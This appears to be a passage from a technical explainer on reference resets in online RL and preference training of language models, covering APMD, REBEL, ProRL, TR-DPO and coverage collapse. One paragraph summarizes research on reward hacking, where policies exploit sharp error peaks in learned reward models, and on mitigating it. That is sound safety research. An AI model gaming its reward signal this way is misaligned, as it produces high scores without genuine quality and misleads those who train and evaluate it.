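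The proof uses the narrowest clipping range guaranteed to leave the target unclipped. For rewards between −R and R, this range runs from e^(−2ηR) to e^(2ηR), or from 0.14 to 7.4 when η = 1/R. PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a β of about 11R. The paper therefore recommends tuning the two settings together, with a tighter clip for a stronger penalty. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage remains an open question.

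### Squared losses on pairs

On-policy REBEL, a variant of a 2024 method, is the closest of the paper's algorithms to DPO and IPO. It draws two responses y and y′ from π_t, obtains a reward for each, and minimizes

[β (log-ratio of y − log-ratio of y′) − (r(y) − r(y′))]²,

with both log-ratios measured from π_t. Unlike IPO's fixed target margin, REBEL's is the actual reward difference divided by β. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels, as it does in DPO, so the loss is lowest exactly at the APMD target. The paper proves that on-policy REBEL is coverage-preserving. The samples and gradient steps it needs grow as C_base/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant for the scale of the problem.

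The Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models were trained with a related loss on single responses, also with the current policy as the reference. K2's version subtracts the average reward for the prompt, which pulls each update toward π_t. The paper still proves a guarantee for this version, but the number of steps required grows slightly faster, as ε^(−3.5).

The paper argues that a squared-loss version of online DPO with known rewards is prone to coverage collapse because its reference stays fixed. This follows directly if the trainer draws new responses after every step, because each step is then 4β times the gradient of the KL-penalized reward, which is the update the collapse theorem covers. The theorem no longer applies if the trainer takes many steps on each batch.

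### Assumptions about policies and rewards

The complete guarantees cover softmax-linear policies, which have the form

π(y|x) ∝ exp(φ(x,y) · θ).

Training adjusts only the weights θ and keeps the features φ fixed, much like training a single layer on top of a frozen language model. The reward must be linear in the same features. The trainer observes the reward of every sampled response and draws fresh samples in every round. A whole response counts as one action, so the theory leaves out the difficulties that come from long token sequences.

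The assumption of a known reward matters most for preference training. Over many rounds, APMD approaches the policy that maximizes the reward r, with no remaining penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r comes from a learned reward model, that policy may be badly overoptimized.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suggest another way resets might reduce this risk. They argue that a reward model's mistakes often form sharp peaks, where a small change to a response raises its score a lot but barely changes its quality. Training that favors small gradients tends to settle on flatter maxima, avoiding these peaks. On TL;DR summaries, they found that resets led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. An explicit penalty on gradient size improved results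 further. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which text generation doesn't have, and it doesn't rule out broad, flat regions where the reward model is wrong.

### ProRL's periodic resets

The best-known practical example is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), after a few hundred steps with a fixed reference, the accumulated KL penalty dominates the objective and progress stalls. ProRL therefore periodically copies the current policy into the reference and clears the optimizer's stored averages.

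In *Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for about 16,000 GPU-hours, divided into eight runs. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they simply extended the first run, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, the second run continued to improve with the same settings. Over the full training, they report gains of 14.7 percent on math, 13.9 percent on coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

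The second run is the cleanest evidence, but it reset the optimizer along with the reference, so either reset could have restored progress. Later resets coincided with new data, changes to the reward, more responses per prompt or a longer context. The experiments don't test for coverage collapse. The researchers describe a penalty that had become too restrictive, which is closer to the problem of a strong fixed penalty than to coverage collapse.

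The form of the penalty may explain how it could dominate even though their β was only 0.0001. For each sampled token, the penalty adds a gradient weight of β(π_ref/π − 1), which grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. If training has made a token 10,000 times less likely than under the reference, the weight is about 1, comparable to an ordinary advantage in GRPO. Such tokens are rare, but a large batch can contain some.

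### Fast online learning without resets

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* offers a different explanation for the success of online training, with the reference held fixed throughout. It measures temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. If the best response leads all others by some minimum margin, a sufficiently accurate reward model identifies it, and the regret drops to zero. Under this margin assumption and several technical ones, the total expected regret of an online run stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts. The earlier bound, for how closely the policy matches the KL-regularized optimum, grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

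As expected, regret per round in a simulation with six possible responses was nearly zero well before round 100, although the policy continued to sample responses at random. Online DPO and online RLHF gave almost identical curves.

This result helps explain why simple online methods learn quickly, but not why they beat offline ones. The same paper proves that expected regret also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons when the dataset is fixed and sampled from the reference. The offline bound has better constants because online sampling can make some informative pairs rarer. With η = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the exponential rate in the online bound is about 3,000 times slower than in the offline bound.

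The analysis also rules out coverage collapse by assuming that each new policy is the exact optimum for the fitted reward, so gradient steps can't introduce errors. Its regret measure depends only on which response ranks first, so a model can have zero regret and still rarely produce the best answer.

### Resets on fixed preference data

Offline training can copy APMD's reference resets, as TR-DPO does, but it can't draw fresh samples or get rewards for them. The KL condition in each round uses an average over the new policy's own responses, so a trainer can't check it from fixed preference pairs.

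Recorded choices are also a poor substitute for reward differences. Suppose two responses are equally good and the dataset contains one judgment between them. On-policy REBEL would compute a reward difference of zero and leave their relative probabilities alone in every round. IPO with β = 0.5 would count the same arbitrary label as new evidence after each reset and widen the log-probability margin by 1 each time, so after ten rounds the odds of the recorded winner would have risen by a factor of about 22,000.

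Offline DPO also doesn't have the problem that APMD solves. REINFORCE rarely trains on an unlikely response because the policy seldom samples it, but offline DPO trains on every pair in the dataset, however unlikely the two responses have become under the policy. Resets counter DPO's fading gradient, but so does a smaller β. A reset adds no training signal for good responses outside the dataset. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect TR-DPO to outperform DPO with a well-chosen β.

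A developer who can generate and score new responses only occasionally could still follow APMD fairly closely. In each round, they would sample from the latest policy, make that policy the reference, and train for many steps with REBEL's loss before sampling again. Iterative DPO has the same structure when it resets the reference each round, but it learns from choices between responses rather than differences in their rewards. For a given final policy, many rounds with a strong penalty are better in theory than a few rounds with a weak one, but they require generating and scoring new responses more often.
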